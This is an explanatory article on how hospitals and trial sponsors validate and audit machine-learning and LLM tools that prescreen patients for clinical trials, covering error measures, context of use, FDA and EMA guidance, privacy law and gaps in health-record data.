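# Validating and auditing machine-learning tools that match patients to clinical trials

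## How patients are screened for trials and what the software does

A clinical trial tests a drug, device or other treatment on volunteers according to a written plan called the protocol. Every protocol lists eligibility criteria, which include the conditions a patient must meet (inclusion criteria) and those that rule a patient out (exclusion criteria). Patient-trial matching means comparing patients with these criteria. Hospitals, trial sponsors and software companies now do part of this with machine-learning tools that search health records and genomic reports for people who may qualify.

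Slow recruitment ends 20% to 40% of cancer trials early, as Knapen, van Kruchten and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* (2026). A matching tool could help, but it can also miss eligible patients and overload staff by flagging too many ineligible ones. Validation means measuring how often the tool makes each error before a hospital relies on it, and auditing means continuing to measure this once the tool is in use.

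### From protocol to enrolment

Recruitment starts with prescreening, in which staff search existing records for possible candidates before anyone contacts a patient. *Screening for Research Studies*, guidance from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), lets staff read charts, scans and pathology reports before the patient consents if an ethics board has approved the procedure, but does not let them draw blood. *Screening Tests Prior to Study Enrollment* (1998), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), similarly lets investigators use the result of a test the patient needed anyway, but requires them to obtain consent before doing a test whose only purpose is to determine eligibility.

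If a candidate looks suitable, the research team or the patient's own doctor contacts the patient, explains the trial and asks for consent. Formal screening follows, with the examinations, blood tests and scans required by the protocol. Patients who pass can enrol; research staff call the others screen failures. Prescreening can only produce a list of people worth approaching, because a record search cannot check some criteria. Campillo-Gimenez, Buscail and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the pre-screening of eligible patients in order to increase enrollment*, give the example of a negative HIV test on the day of enrolment.

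*Feasibility of EHR-based prescreening for an adjuvant breast cancer trial* (Alkhafaji, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes recruitment for one trial at a public hospital system in Texas, from prescreening with electronic health records (EHRs) to enrollment. The trial wanted patients who had taken hormone-blocking drugs for two to five years after breast cancer surgery and whose cancer had a high risk of returning. A database query selected 123 of 829 breast cancer patients. A coordinator read all 123 charts and found 18 eligible patients, and clinicians found three more whom the query had missed. Staff alerted the treating clinician up to a week before a scheduled visit and contacted the patient to introduce the trial. Of the 21 eligible patients, 11 declined, one did not come to her visit, and nine consented. One of the nine withdrew, so eight enrolled. Far more of the known candidates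 declined than were missed by the query, and better matching would not have prevented those refusals.

### Why prescreening is slow and misses people

Most prescreening is still manual. In *The Truth Is, We Must Miss Some*, La Rosa, Vaterkowski and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 people who work on cancer trials in France. The interviewees described a quick first look at a few facts, such as tumour stage, earlier treatment and general fitness, followed by a full chart review against all the criteria. One oncologist said there are usually 60. The chart review takes a coordinator about 20 minutes per patient, according to estimates in *Translating evidence into practice*. At that rate, reading the 829 Texas charts would have taken about 276 hours for one trial.

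Nobody reads all the charts, so initial screening depends on doctors remembering which trials are open while they see patients. The French oncologists admitted that some of them forget a trial is still recruiting, and that the list of early-phase trials changes so often that one team had given up updating it.

Campillo-Gimenez and colleagues counted the eligible patients that specialists missed at a cancer centre in Rennes. The specialists discussed 286 reports on patients with prostate cancer while four trials were recruiting, and they proposed 26 patients. A later systematic review, with the trials' principal investigator settling disagreements, identified 37. Meetings with more prostate cancer cases on the agenda proposed a smaller share of them. The research assistant who read every report picked 83 patients, but the investigator rejected most of the extra ones, usually because of facts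 that the reports left implicit. Software that reads everything faces the same difficulty because much of the information on eligibility is in written notes rather than coded fields, as Aggarwal and Bhatt (2026) point out in *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials*.

Better prescreening can increase enrolment only to a limited extent. *Increasing patient participation in oncology clinical trials* summarises a US meta-analysis in which 56% of cancer patients had no available trial, 22% did not meet the criteria, 15% were eligible but did not enrol, and 8% took part. Searching a hospital's own trials more thoroughly can help enrol only the 15%, some of whom presumably declined. Reaching the 56% would mean looking at trials elsewhere, which hospitals seldom do, according to Knapen and colleagues.

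### Starting from a trial or from a patient

In trial-centred matching, a study team searches a hospital's patients to fill one trial. In patient-centred matching, a doctor searches the open trials on behalf of one patient. Haddad, Helgeson and colleagues (2021) use these terms in *Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence System for Cancer Clinical Trial Eligibility Screening*.

Trial-centred and patient-centred searches both assess patient-trial pairs, meaning one patient considered for one trial, but they fail in different ways. A trial-centred search covers hundreds or thousands of patients, few of them eligible, and a patient left off the list may never get a second look. A patient-centred search covers up to 23,000 trials, the number active in the United States according to *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It returns a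 ranked list, and a doctor will probably read only the top, so evaluators tend to count how many of the first ten trials are right for the patient. A good score on one kind of search is weak evidence of how well a tool does the other, so anyone judging a tool should check which kind the developers tested.

### One patient through a typical tool

Anna, an invented patient, is 58 and had surgery for breast cancer three years ago. Her oncologist wants to know which trials might suit her. The steps below follow the general pattern of current tools, such as the open-source system that Abdallah, Nakken and colleagues (2025) describe in *TrialMatchAI*.

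The tool first collects the patient's structured data (coded diagnoses, laboratory values and drug lists) and free text (notes and reports). Anything missing from these records stays missing in every later step. The tool also splits each trial's eligibility text into single criteria. For example, "Oestrogen-receptor-positive, HER2-negative tumour with at least four affected lymph nodes" becomes three criteria.

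The next step is retrieval, which selects what the model will read. There are thousands of trials, so the tool has to shorten the list before it examines any of them closely. TrialGPT, the system that Jin and colleagues built, uses a large language model (LLM) to write up to 32 search keywords for the patient, in order of importance. It runs each keyword through two search engines, one that matches words and one that matches meaning. A trial at position *r* in the results for keyword number *i* scores 1 / (*i* × (*r* + 20)) points, which are added up across all keywords and both engines. A trial ranked first therefore gets 1/21 of a point for the first keyword and a quarter of that for the fourth. On average, the top-ranked 5.5% of the collection contained at least 90% of the relevant trials. When the patient's record is long, a tool can run a similar search inside it and give the model only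 the passages relevant to each criterion.

The model then labels every criterion. For one of the trials on Anna's shortlist, the result might look like this:

| Criterion | What the record holds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion: tumour has oestrogen receptors | Pathology report: positive | Met |
| Inclusion: tumour is negative for HER2, a growth receptor | Pathology report: negative | Met |
| Inclusion: cancer in at least four lymph nodes | Pathology report: 5 of 14 nodes | Met |
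| Inclusion: 24 to 60 months of hormone-blocking drugs | Drug list: letrozole for 31 months | Met |
| Inclusion: able to do at least light work | Nothing on daily functioning | Unknown |
| Exclusion: earlier clot in a deep vein | Note: suspected clot, scan clear | Not met |
| Exclusion: another cancer in the past five years | Nothing | Unknown |

When a criterion is an exclusion, "not met" means that it does not rule the patient out. Inconsistent wording in protocols makes exclusions harder to interpret. For example, "Pregnancy" and "The patient should not be pregnant" can express the same rule. For this reason, Jin and colleagues gave their model separate labels for inclusion and exclusion criteria.

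Matching software often can't determine whether a patient meets a criterion. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence clinical trial matching system* (Alexander, Solomon and colleagues, 2020) tested an IBM tool on 102 lung cancer patients. The tool marked 8,088 of 11,467 criterion checks, about 70%, as needing further action.

How the tool combines the labels can therefore decide the outcome. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) compares four rules for turning TrialGPT's labels into one verdict. The strictest accepts a patient only if every inclusion criterion is met, so it would drop Anna because nobody recorded how active she is. The most permissive, which did best on the development data, accepts a patient unless some criterion clearly fails, so it would keep her. Some tools give a graded answer. The pipeline in *Toward an AI Reasoning-Enabled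 System for Patient-Clinical Trial Matching* (2025) has a category for patients who could become eligible later, which would fit Anna if she had taken letrozole for 22 months.

The tool repeats this for each trial on the shortlist, then ranks the trials. It could sort them by the share of inclusion criteria met, here four out of five, or use an overall score from the LLM. In Jin and colleagues' tests, 67% of the top ten trials were right when ranked by the LLM's eligibility score, compared with 57% when ranked by the share of inclusion criteria met. In a trial-centred search, the tool would rank patients instead.

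Finally, a coordinator gets the list with the labels and the passages they are based on, checks the pathology report, and asks the oncologist about the two unknowns. No one talks to Anna about a trial until these checks are done.

### From database queries to language models

The earliest tools ran database queries and hand-written rules over coded fields, and they could save time. *Employing Computers for the Recruitment into Clinical Trials*, a 2014 systematic review, summarises one evaluation in which screening time per eligible patient fell from 18 minutes to 6. The time fell because staff opened fewer charts of ineligible patients, even though they spent longer on each chart. *A Real-Time Automated Patient Screening System for Clinical Trials Eligibility* reports that coordinators in an emergency department spent 38.5% of their time on electronic screening without an automated tool and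 25.6% with it.

Hospitals still use such queries, and the Texas study shows their main weakness. The query could not use scanned pathology reports, where tumour size, grade and lymph node counts were recorded. It wrongly put forward 105 patients, 71 of whom were ineligible because of those features.

IBM's Watson for Clinical Trial Matching added natural language processing, which extracts facts from written text. Haddad and colleagues tested it on 318 breast cancer patients and four trials at the Mayo Clinic. Its decisions to include or exclude patients were correct 87.6% of the time in the group whose extracted facts nobody had checked, and 90.6% in the group whose facts staff had corrected. The task was easier than real prescreening because both Watson and the nurses who supplied the correct answers considered only four properties of the cancer and its treatment, not the full protocols.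 Alexander and colleagues, working in Melbourne, entered the patient data by hand, so their study did not test how well the software reads notes. Both papers had co-authors from IBM.

TrialGPT, published in 2024 by a team led from the National Institutes of Health, used GPT-4, a general-purpose LLM from OpenAI, without training it for the task. Three physicians checked its labels on 1,015 patient-criterion pairs and judged 87.3% correct by consensus. Individual experts scored 88.7% to 90.0% against the same consensus. TrialGPT's figure isn't comparable to Watson's 87.6%, which counts whole eligibility decisions rather than single criteria. The sampled trials had about ten criteria each, and if errors were independent, a tool this accurate would get all ten right only about a quarter of the time. The practical effect is probably milder, because on exclusion criteria the model tended to confuse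 "not excluded", "not enough information" and "not applicable", which often leaves the eligibility decision unchanged.

The same paper reports that TrialGPT cut screening time by 42.6% in a test with two doctors, six cancer trials and six partly invented patient descriptions. For each of the 36 patient-trial pairs, one doctor worked with TrialGPT's output and the other without it. The larger test collections also consisted of patient summaries, averaging roughly 90 to 160 words, whereas hospital records are far longer and messier. Research teams have since tested successors in clinics, including TrialGPT 2.0. In *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) assessed TrialGPT 2.0 on both whether the patient was eligible for a trial and whether doctors would recommend it.

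### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Scoring a tool means comparing its output with the correct answer for each patient-trial pair. An eligible patient whom the tool flags is a true positive, and an eligible patient whom it leaves unflagged is a false negative. An ineligible patient is a false positive if flagged and a true negative if not. Suppose a tool searches 1,000 patients for one trial, and 50 of them are truly eligible:

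| | Eligible | Ineligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 true positives (TP) | 60 false positives (FP) | 100 |
| Unflagged | 10 false negatives (FN) | 890 true negatives (TN) | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Four measures follow from these counts:

- Sensitivity, the share of eligible patients whom the tool flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 40 / 50 = 80%
- Specificity, the share of ineligible patients whom it leaves unflagged: TN / (TN + FP) = 890 / 950 = 93.7%
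- Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who are eligible: TP / (TP + FP) = 40 / 100 = 40%
- Negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged patients who are ineligible: TN / (TN + FN) = 890 / 900 = 98.9%

Computer scientists usually call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value (PPV) "precision". Sensitivity matters most to patients, and this tool missed ten who were eligible. PPV determines how many charts staff read for each candidate they find. Here they read 100 charts to find 40 candidates. Positive and negative predictive value also depend on prevalence, the share of searched patients who are eligible.

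Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure of a tool when few patients qualify. The tool in the table scores 93%, which is lower than the 95% a tool would score by flagging nobody.

In the Melbourne study, Watson put forward 221 patient-trial pairs, 52 of them wrongly, and excluded 799, 34 of them wrongly. These counts give a positive predictive value (PPV) of 169 / 221, or 76.5%, and a sensitivity of 169 / 203, or 83.3%. Watson therefore missed one match in six, despite its headline accuracy of 91.6%.

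Alexander and colleagues could calculate sensitivity because clinicians had worked out the correct answer for every pair, including the excluded ones. Most hospitals don't have these answers. In Texas, a coordinator had read every flagged chart, so the PPV was easy to calculate at 18/123, or 15%. The query also found 18 of the 21 patients known to be eligible, or 86%, but Alkhafaji and colleagues decline to call this sensitivity because nobody had systematically reviewed the 706 unflagged patients. Any other eligible patients among them would lower the true figure.

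## Deciding what the tool may do and which rules apply

The coordinator read only the charts that the Texas query selected, and nobody systematically checked the other 706 patients. If the hospital had used the query only to sort the charts, and the coordinator had still read all 829, the query's mistakes would have wasted time but would not have caused the hospital to miss any candidates. The same error rate can be harmless or serious depending on how the hospital uses the tool, so the team has to decide on that use before it tests anything.

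### Writing down the context of use

Regulators call the job the context of use. In FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for drug developers, the agency defines it as the specific role and scope of a model in answering a question. Developers should also state what other evidence will count besides the model's output. For the hospital that treats Anna, the invented breast cancer patient, the statement might look like this:

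| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which patients should a coordinator consider for one breast cancer trial? |
| Patients | Adults who had breast cancer surgery here in the past six years |
| Trial | Protocol version 3 only; a new version needs a new test |
| Data | Coded diagnoses, drug lists, laboratory values, clinic notes, typed pathology reports; no scanned documents |
| Output | A weekly list of flagged patients, with a label and supporting passage for each criterion |
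| Missing facts | "Unknown" never removes a patient |
| Patients whom staff see | All flagged patients, plus a monthly sample of unflagged ones |
| Human check | A coordinator reads the chart before anyone contacts the patient |
| Final decision | The investigator, after consent and formal screening |
| Forbidden uses | Contacting patients automatically; searching for other trials |

Someone filling in the data line in Texas would have had to notice that the query could not use scanned pathology reports.

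The line stating which patients staff see is easy to leave vague. "A human reviews the results" can mean that a coordinator opens every chart or only the flagged ones. If she opens only the flagged ones, she can catch patients the tool flagged wrongly but not eligible patients it failed to flag.

A written statement is even more important because the trial protocol may not mention the tool. Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, point out that most reporting standards for medical AI cover tools that are being studied. Recruitment software influences who gets screened without being studied itself, and an inspector may later need to reconstruct how it did so.

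*TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* (Kern, 2026) describes a tool with this kind of role for a phase I cancer trial, an early trial of safety and dose. An LLM extracts seven facts from a short written case, and fixed rules sort the case as eligible, not eligible or ambiguous. For an ambiguous case, the tool emails the investigator to ask for the missing facts. If there is no reply, it asks again after 24 hours and refers the case for manual review after 48. The investigator receives all three lists, approves them and keeps the final decision. How well this protects rejected patients depends on whether the investigator reopens their records or just approves the list.

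### Three roles for the same software

Suppose a tool misreads the note about Anna's suspected clot and concludes that she had one, which would rule her out of the trial. What happens next depends on its role:

| Role | Effect of the mistake | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering a work list | Anna drops towards the bottom | The coordinator, if she reads that far |
| Excluding patients without human review | Anna disappears from the search | Nobody, unless someone samples the excluded patients |
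| Recommending trials to a doctor | The trial drops down Anna's list or off it | Her oncologist, if he already knows the trial |

Ordering a work list seems the safest role for a tool only if staff read the whole list. At 20 minutes per chart, a coordinator with 40 hours available would read 120 of the 829 Texas charts. The tool would in effect exclude the other 709, even if its documentation said it only ordered the list. A hospital in this position should judge the tool by how many eligible patients are among the charts its staff will read.

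Automatic exclusion saves the most time and needs the strongest evidence, since no one will notice a mistake. A hospital can reduce the risk by letting the tool exclude patients only on facts the hospital records reliably, such as age, and having a person review all other cases.

When a tool recommends trials, an oncologist who knows the patient checks them and can reject any that are unsuitable. But the oncologist can't easily spot a suitable trial that the tool left out, because the list is drawn from thousands. Recommending trials is also the role closest to medical advice. FDA notes that a model may legally be a medical device, depending on its intended use, and leaves that question to its separate guidance on devices.

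Wójcik and colleagues propose basing the amount of oversight on how much a tool does on its own and how much its output can affect the trial. That seems right for these three roles, though they describe their framework as preliminary and nobody has validated it.

### What each error costs

Staff spend time checking each patient the tool wrongly flags. The Texas query wrongly flagged 105 patients. At 20 minutes per chart, reading their records would take 35 hours, or nearly two hours for each of the 18 eligible patients it found.

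The consequences are worse if the chart doesn't reveal the mistake. The patient may then consent, travel to the hospital and go through blood tests and scans, only to fail formal screening. Kern says about 25% of patients in phase I cancer trials fail at this stage, but he takes the figure from earlier papers and has no data of his own. The figure also isn't an error rate for prescreening, because some patients presumably fail on new tests whose results no record search could have predicted. A hospital's own screening log is a better source, particularly if staff write down which criterion each patient failed and whether the answer was already in the record.

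When the tool misses an eligible patient, that patient isn't offered the trial. No one complains, because neither the patient nor the doctor knows the trial was an option. In Texas, eight of the 21 patients known to be eligible enrolled, so at that rate a trial would lose about one participant for every three eligible patients missed. Kern cites studies in which 55% to 80% of eligible patients agreed to enrol when invited, which would raise the loss to about two. How much the patient loses is harder to estimate, since nobody knows in advance whether the treatment works.

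Flagging a patient late can have the same effect as missing them. Kern cites earlier work in which notification came 48 hours after a scan showed the cancer was growing, and by then 20% of patients had started another treatment. For a trial like this, the context of use should state how often the search runs.

Dollar estimates for recruitment delays don't help much in pricing either error. Wójcik and colleagues cite an estimate of about $40,000 for the average day of delay in drug development. Qian (2026), in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, gives $600,000 to $8 million a day in lost revenue, citing industry estimates but no named study. The two figures measure different things, and neither is the cost of missing one patient, which may not delay a large trial at all.

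Qian argues that the expense of human review, validation and privacy controls can cancel out the time a tool saves. This is plausible, but it is based on a theoretical framework rather than measured costs.

A team can state the trade-off without assigning a monetary value to a patient by deciding how many extra charts it would read to find one more eligible person. Reading thirty charts, for example, would take about ten hours. The team should record its answer before seeing any results and use it to help choose the threshold, the score above which the tool flags a patient.

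### The seven steps of FDA's draft guidance

FDA's draft sets out a procedure for making these judgements. TrialTriage is a useful test case because Kern describes it in detail, although he has tried it only on invented patients and a hypothetical trial.

Step 1 is to define the question of interest. For TrialTriage, it could be "Which patients with pancreatic cancer should the team approach about this trial?" Step 2 is to define the context of use. In TrialTriage, an LLM extracts the facts, rules sort the patients, and an investigator approves the result.

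Step 3 is to assess model risk, which combines two ratings. Model influence is the weight that the model's output carries relative to other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be, given its severity and probability. Developers rate the two independently and ignore how they use the model when rating the consequence, so adding a human check lowers the influence but leaves the consequence unchanged.

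FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In one, a model's output alone determines which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. The model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the model risk is high. In the other, a camera system checks how full drug vials are, while staff separately measure a sample from each batch. A wrong decision would still be serious, but the model has little influence, so FDA rates the risk as medium.

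TrialTriage arguably needs two ratings. Its influence is low when it wrongly accepts a patient, because formal screening should reveal the error before the patient gets the drug. If it wrongly rejects a patient and the investigator approves the list without opening the records, its influence is high. The consequence of a wrong rejection is debatable. FDA's draft is about safety, effectiveness and drug quality, so a sponsor might rate a lost trial offer low. A hospital treating people with advanced pancreatic cancer has good reason to rate it higher.

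Step 4 is to plan how to show that the model is credible, with stricter standards for higher risk. FDA asks developers to describe the model, its training and its data, and to test it on data independent of the development data. Every performance figure should come with a confidence interval. If people work with the model, the evaluation should measure how well people and model perform together.

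In Kern's study, three LLMs wrote 90 cases, each two or three sentences long, to test TrialTriage. In an early run, more than half of the results on one model's cases disagreed with the answer key. The rules recognised "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" but not "pancreatic cancer". Kern corrected the rules and scored the same cases again, and TrialTriage then agreed with the key on all 90 (95% confidence interval 96% to 100%). The correction was sensible, but it made those cases part of the development data, so the 100% agreement is not the result of an independent test.

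A plan for real use would need health records that were not used to build the tool, repeated runs on the same records, and a count of how many of the tool's mistakes investigators catch. The repeated runs are needed because Kern has not tested whether TrialTriage gives the same answer twice. FDA also asks which data went into a pre-trained model. Any hospital that rents a commercial LLM could find this difficult to answer, because the vendor may not disclose the data.

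Step 5 is to carry out the plan, and step 6 is to report the results along with any departures from the plan. Kern's rule change would belong in such a report. Step 7 is to decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use. If it isn't, the developer can:

- add other evidence, so that the model carries less weight
- test more rigorously or add development data
- add controls that reduce the risk
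- change the modelling approach
- narrow or abandon the context of use.

For TrialTriage, adding other evidence would mean having investigators read the records of all rejected patients until the tool has results from real patients. This would lose much of the time the tool saves, but it would produce the data needed for a proper test.

### When the draft applies to recruitment

FDA's draft covers AI that produces information or data to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. These decisions include steps sponsors take under FDA's rules as well as FDA's own rulings. The draft does not cover AI used for "operational efficiencies", such as internal workflows and resource allocation, as long as it does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. FDA does not mention recruitment in either category.

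The draft probably doesn't cover a tool that sorts a coordinator's work list if staff recheck every criterion before enrolment. It does cover a tool when its answer replaces a check that the protocol requires. For example, the trial team might accept the tool's finding that Anna never had a blood clot, without asking her or reading her notes. If the trial drug raises the risk of clots, a mistake could injure her.

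The hard case is a tool that keeps missing the same sort of patient, such as people whose earlier treatment was at another hospital. Formal screening can't correct this because those patients never reach it, so the trial tests the drug on a narrower group. Whether this makes the results less reliable is debatable. FDA encourages sponsors who are unsure about the scope to get in touch early, and a sponsor in this position probably should.

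The guidance is still a draft. FDA's drug centre lists it as one on its page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, and FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* includes no final version among its entries for 12 January to 20 October 2026. At an industry meeting in June, FDA official Anindita Saha said that companies had asked for practical examples and that drug developers already use AI to select trial patients (Eglovitch, 2026, in *DIA*).

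Eglovitch (2026) reports in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* that FDA's drug centre plans to issue guidance on software assurance for AI-based systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations. Searching for both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence" may help readers find it, because FDA now uses the second term in place of the first under an executive order (FDA, 2026).

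### Official advice

Even a final version of the FDA guidance would be a recommendation rather than law, so companies could take another approach if it satisfied the underlying statutes and regulations.

The same goes for the ten principles that FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published in January 2026. A law firm's summary, McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, notes that they are not even formal industry guidance. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) calls for a well-defined context of use, validation in proportion to risk, and tests of the complete system, including how people interact with it. It also calls for scheduled monitoring and plain-language information for users and patients. The principles concern AI that generates or analyses evidence about drugs, so a simple work list may fall outside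 them too. A hospital can still reasonably use them as a checklist when questioning a vendor.

ICH E6(R3) is the current international standard for good clinical practice, the rules on how to run a trial and keep its records. In a presentation published by EMA, Bregnhoj lists the headings of its section on computerised systems, including training, security, validation, system release, system failure and user management. A recruitment tool that forms part of a trial's systems would need documentation addressing each heading.

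The standard's legal weight differs between regions. FDA issued it as final guidance in September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Such guidance is not legally binding in the United States (Bieze, *FDA Publishes ICH E6(R3)*, 2025), but a sponsor can make it binding on a hospital by contract. In the European Union, the Clinical Trials Regulation requires sponsors and investigators to take the ICH guidelines into account. The principles and Annex 1 took effect there on 23 July 2025, and Annex 2 follows on 15 January 2027 (EMA, *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice*, 2026).

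### Privacy and ethics-board review

The HIPAA Privacy Rule is the main US law on searching health records. It binds hospitals, insurers and the contractors who handle records for them, but usually not drug sponsors. Section 164.512(i) allows two ways to search records for research before patients have given permission. Researchers may review records to prepare for research if they declare that they need the information and will not remove it from the hospital. Alternatively, an ethics board or privacy board may waive the need for patients' permission, and it can limit the waiver to recruitment.

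The ban on removing information is a problem for a tool that sends notes to an outside company's LLM. Qian lists data transfer among the concerns about cloud models. A hospital can avoid the transfer by running a model on its own computers, usually at a higher fixed cost. If a vendor handles identifiable records for the hospital, HIPAA requires a contract that commits the vendor to protecting them.

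Ethics-board review is also a legal requirement. FDA says that any use of AI in clinical development must comply with its regulations on informed consent, ethics boards and investigational drugs. The board reviews how a trial finds and approaches patients, and the context-of-use statement contains most of what the board needs to know about the tool.

Validating the tool may require its own review. Kern did not need one because every case was synthetic. A hospital that tests a tool on real records should ask its review board whether the test counts as research, preferably before anyone extracts the data.

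### Discrimination, diversity plans and the EU AI Act

In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule on "patient care decision support tools" under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It forbids health providers that receive federal funds from discriminating through such tools on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Providers must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these characteristics as inputs and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. The deadline for these efforts was 1 May 2025.

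Most matching tools use age and sex as inputs because trial protocols use them as eligibility criteria. The rule concerns tools that support clinical decisions, so it fits a tool that recommends trials to a doctor better than one that sorts a research coordinator's list. A hospital that uses one tool for both purposes would be wise to assume the rule applies.

In December 2022 Congress required sponsors of late-stage drug trials to set enrolment goals by age group, sex, race and ethnicity in diversity action plans. The requirement applies only to trials that start enrolling at least 180 days after FDA publishes final guidance. FDA issued a draft in June 2024 and took it off its website in January 2025, but a court later ordered the agency to restore it. FDA's list of new drug guidance shows no final version up to 20 October 2026, so the requirement has apparently not taken effect. Sponsors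 may still set such goals voluntarily.

The EU AI Act legally binds companies that supply AI systems in the European Union and organisations that use them there. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many AI-based medical devices. The law firm Simmons & Simmons considers most AI used in developing and supplying medicines to fall outside the high-risk category (*The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles*, 2026). This is a lawyer's opinion about medicines in general, and it applies less clearly to a tool that advises doctors on individual patients than to one that sorts a list.

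The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A hospital or vendor planning around either deadline should check it in the current consolidated text of the Act and record the date of the check in the context-of-use statement.

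## Checking the health records for gaps

A context-of-use statement names the data a tool may read. The next step is to check how often those data contain the facts needed to apply the trial's eligibility criteria. If nobody recorded how active Anna is, a better model won't help determine whether she meets a criterion about activity.

### Counting what the records contain

The count takes four steps:

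1. List every eligibility criterion and split it into single facts. "Kidney inflammation from lupus, with a biopsy in the past year" needs two facts, the diagnosis and the biopsy date.
2. Find every place where staff might record each fact, such as a coded field, a type of note or a scanned report.
3. Count the patients for whom the fact is present. Then count how many of those entries are recent enough for the protocol, and how many of the recent ones the tool can read.
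4. Repeat the count for groups of patients who may have thinner records.

The lupus example comes from Köpcke, Trinczek and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of data completeness in the electronic health record*, who compared trial criteria with the records of five German university hospitals. They located the right fields by asking database administrators, searching field names for keywords and asking the clinical staff who fill in the forms. It helps to ask the staff because departments design their own forms, and an administrator may not know which boxes doctors use.

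An entry can be present but out of date. In the Texas study, Alkhafaji and colleagues had to check by hand whether patients were still taking their hormone-blocking drugs, because drug lists rarely show promptly that someone has stopped. New diagnoses can also arrive late. Girardeau, Doods and colleagues (2017) explain in *Leveraging the EHR4CR platform to support patient inclusion in academic studies* that a diagnosis reached their Paris hospital's searchable database only after a doctor had coded it and the database had imported it. Because of that delay, a search could miss eligible patients for a trial that enrols people within days of a heart attack.

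Completeness should also be measured only among patients who would be expected to have the data. Girardeau and colleagues give the example of HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. It is missing for most patients because most don't have diabetes, so the useful figure is the share of diabetic patients who have a result.

Checking for gaps doesn't show whether the entries are correct. Köpcke and colleagues cite a review of British hospital coding in which 96.5% of diagnosis codes were accurate under an early version of the coding system and 77% under a later one. A team can check the accuracy of its codes by comparing a sample with the original notes.

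### From coded fields to free text

The German hospitals each picked three trials, none sponsored by a drug company. The 15 trials had 351 criteria, which Köpcke and colleagues split into 706 patient characteristics, or single facts. They counted only numbers and coded fields, because none of the hospitals could reliably extract facts from free text. A suitable field existed for 55% of the characteristics, and staff had filled it in for 64% of patients on average. Multiplying the two percentages gives an overall completeness of 35%.

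The average hides large differences:

| Kind of fact | Share with a field | Share of patients with the field filled in | Overall completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 95% | 94% | 89% |
| Disease or symptom | 81% | 79% | 64% |
| Surgery or other therapy | 74% | 46% | 34% |
| Laboratory or diagnostic result | 54% | 36% | 20% |
| Disease stage | 25% | 45% | 11% |
| Drugs | 35% | 17% | 6% |

A query on these fields could have found adults with a given cancer, but seldom the cancer's stage or the drugs they had taken. Some facts had no field. For example, nine of the 15 trials excluded people who were already in another trial, but the hospitals' records didn't show whether a patient was in one.

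Girardeau and colleagues later tested EHR4CR, a European platform for searching hospital records, on three academic trials in Paris and Münster. They found 114 medical concepts in the eligibility criteria. The hospitals held 89 of them (78%) as structured data and 23 only as free text, and two were missing. The 78% is roughly comparable to the German 55%, not the 35%, because it counts concepts that the hospitals stored rather than patients who had an entry. The comparison is only rough because the two teams defined a concept differently.

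Both studies are now out of date, because record systems have more fields and software can read notes. *Reusing data from HL7 CDA-based shared EHR systems for clinical trial conduct* examined ELGA, Austria's shared health record. ELGA can hold close to 90% of the data items on EHR4CR's lists, and about three quarters in structured form. These figures measure what doctors can record, but doctors may leave many of the fields empty. Surgery, substance use, medical history and clinical scores still tend to be recorded in free text.

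LLMs can recover much of that text. A hospital team in San Antonio ran an adapted TrialGPT on only the progress notes of 149 patients. According to *Translating evidence into practice*, it found nine of the 11 who were eligible for one trial, while a human screener found four. The two it missed scored just below the threshold, so missing notes may not have been the cause. Aggarwal and Bhatt describe RECTIFIER, which read notes to settle 13 criteria that structured data could not. Its accuracy ranged from 97.9% to 100%, depending on the criterion. These results are good, but they measure how well a model reads notes, not how often the notes contain the relevant fact. Nobody appears to have repeated the German count with free text included.

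The closest recent evidence comes from a French cancer centre, where Claessens, Simon and colleagues (2026) tested three LLMs for *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer*. They gave the models the reports that doctors write for tumour board meetings, where specialists discuss each patient's treatment. They first removed criteria that these reports never cover, such as blood results and life expectancy, which left about 46% of the inclusion criteria and 79% of the exclusion criteria across 12 trials, by the counts in their paper. They also dropped 46 of 141 patients because the reports lacked the necessary data. The full record would presumably have filled some of these gaps, so a hospital should count the gaps in the exact documents the tool will receive.

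### What a tool does when evidence is missing

A tool has three options when it finds no evidence on a criterion. It can count the gap against the patient, count it in the patient's favour, or keep the answer as unknown. Suppose a trial of a prostate cancer drug requires that the cancer has not spread (inclusion) and rules out people with diabetes (exclusion):

| Cancer has not spread | Diabetes | Gap counts against | Gap counts in favour | Gap stays unknown |
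|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | No | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible |
| True | No evidence | Rejected | Eligible | Possible |
| No evidence | No | Rejected | Eligible | Possible |
| No evidence | Yes | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| False | No evidence | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

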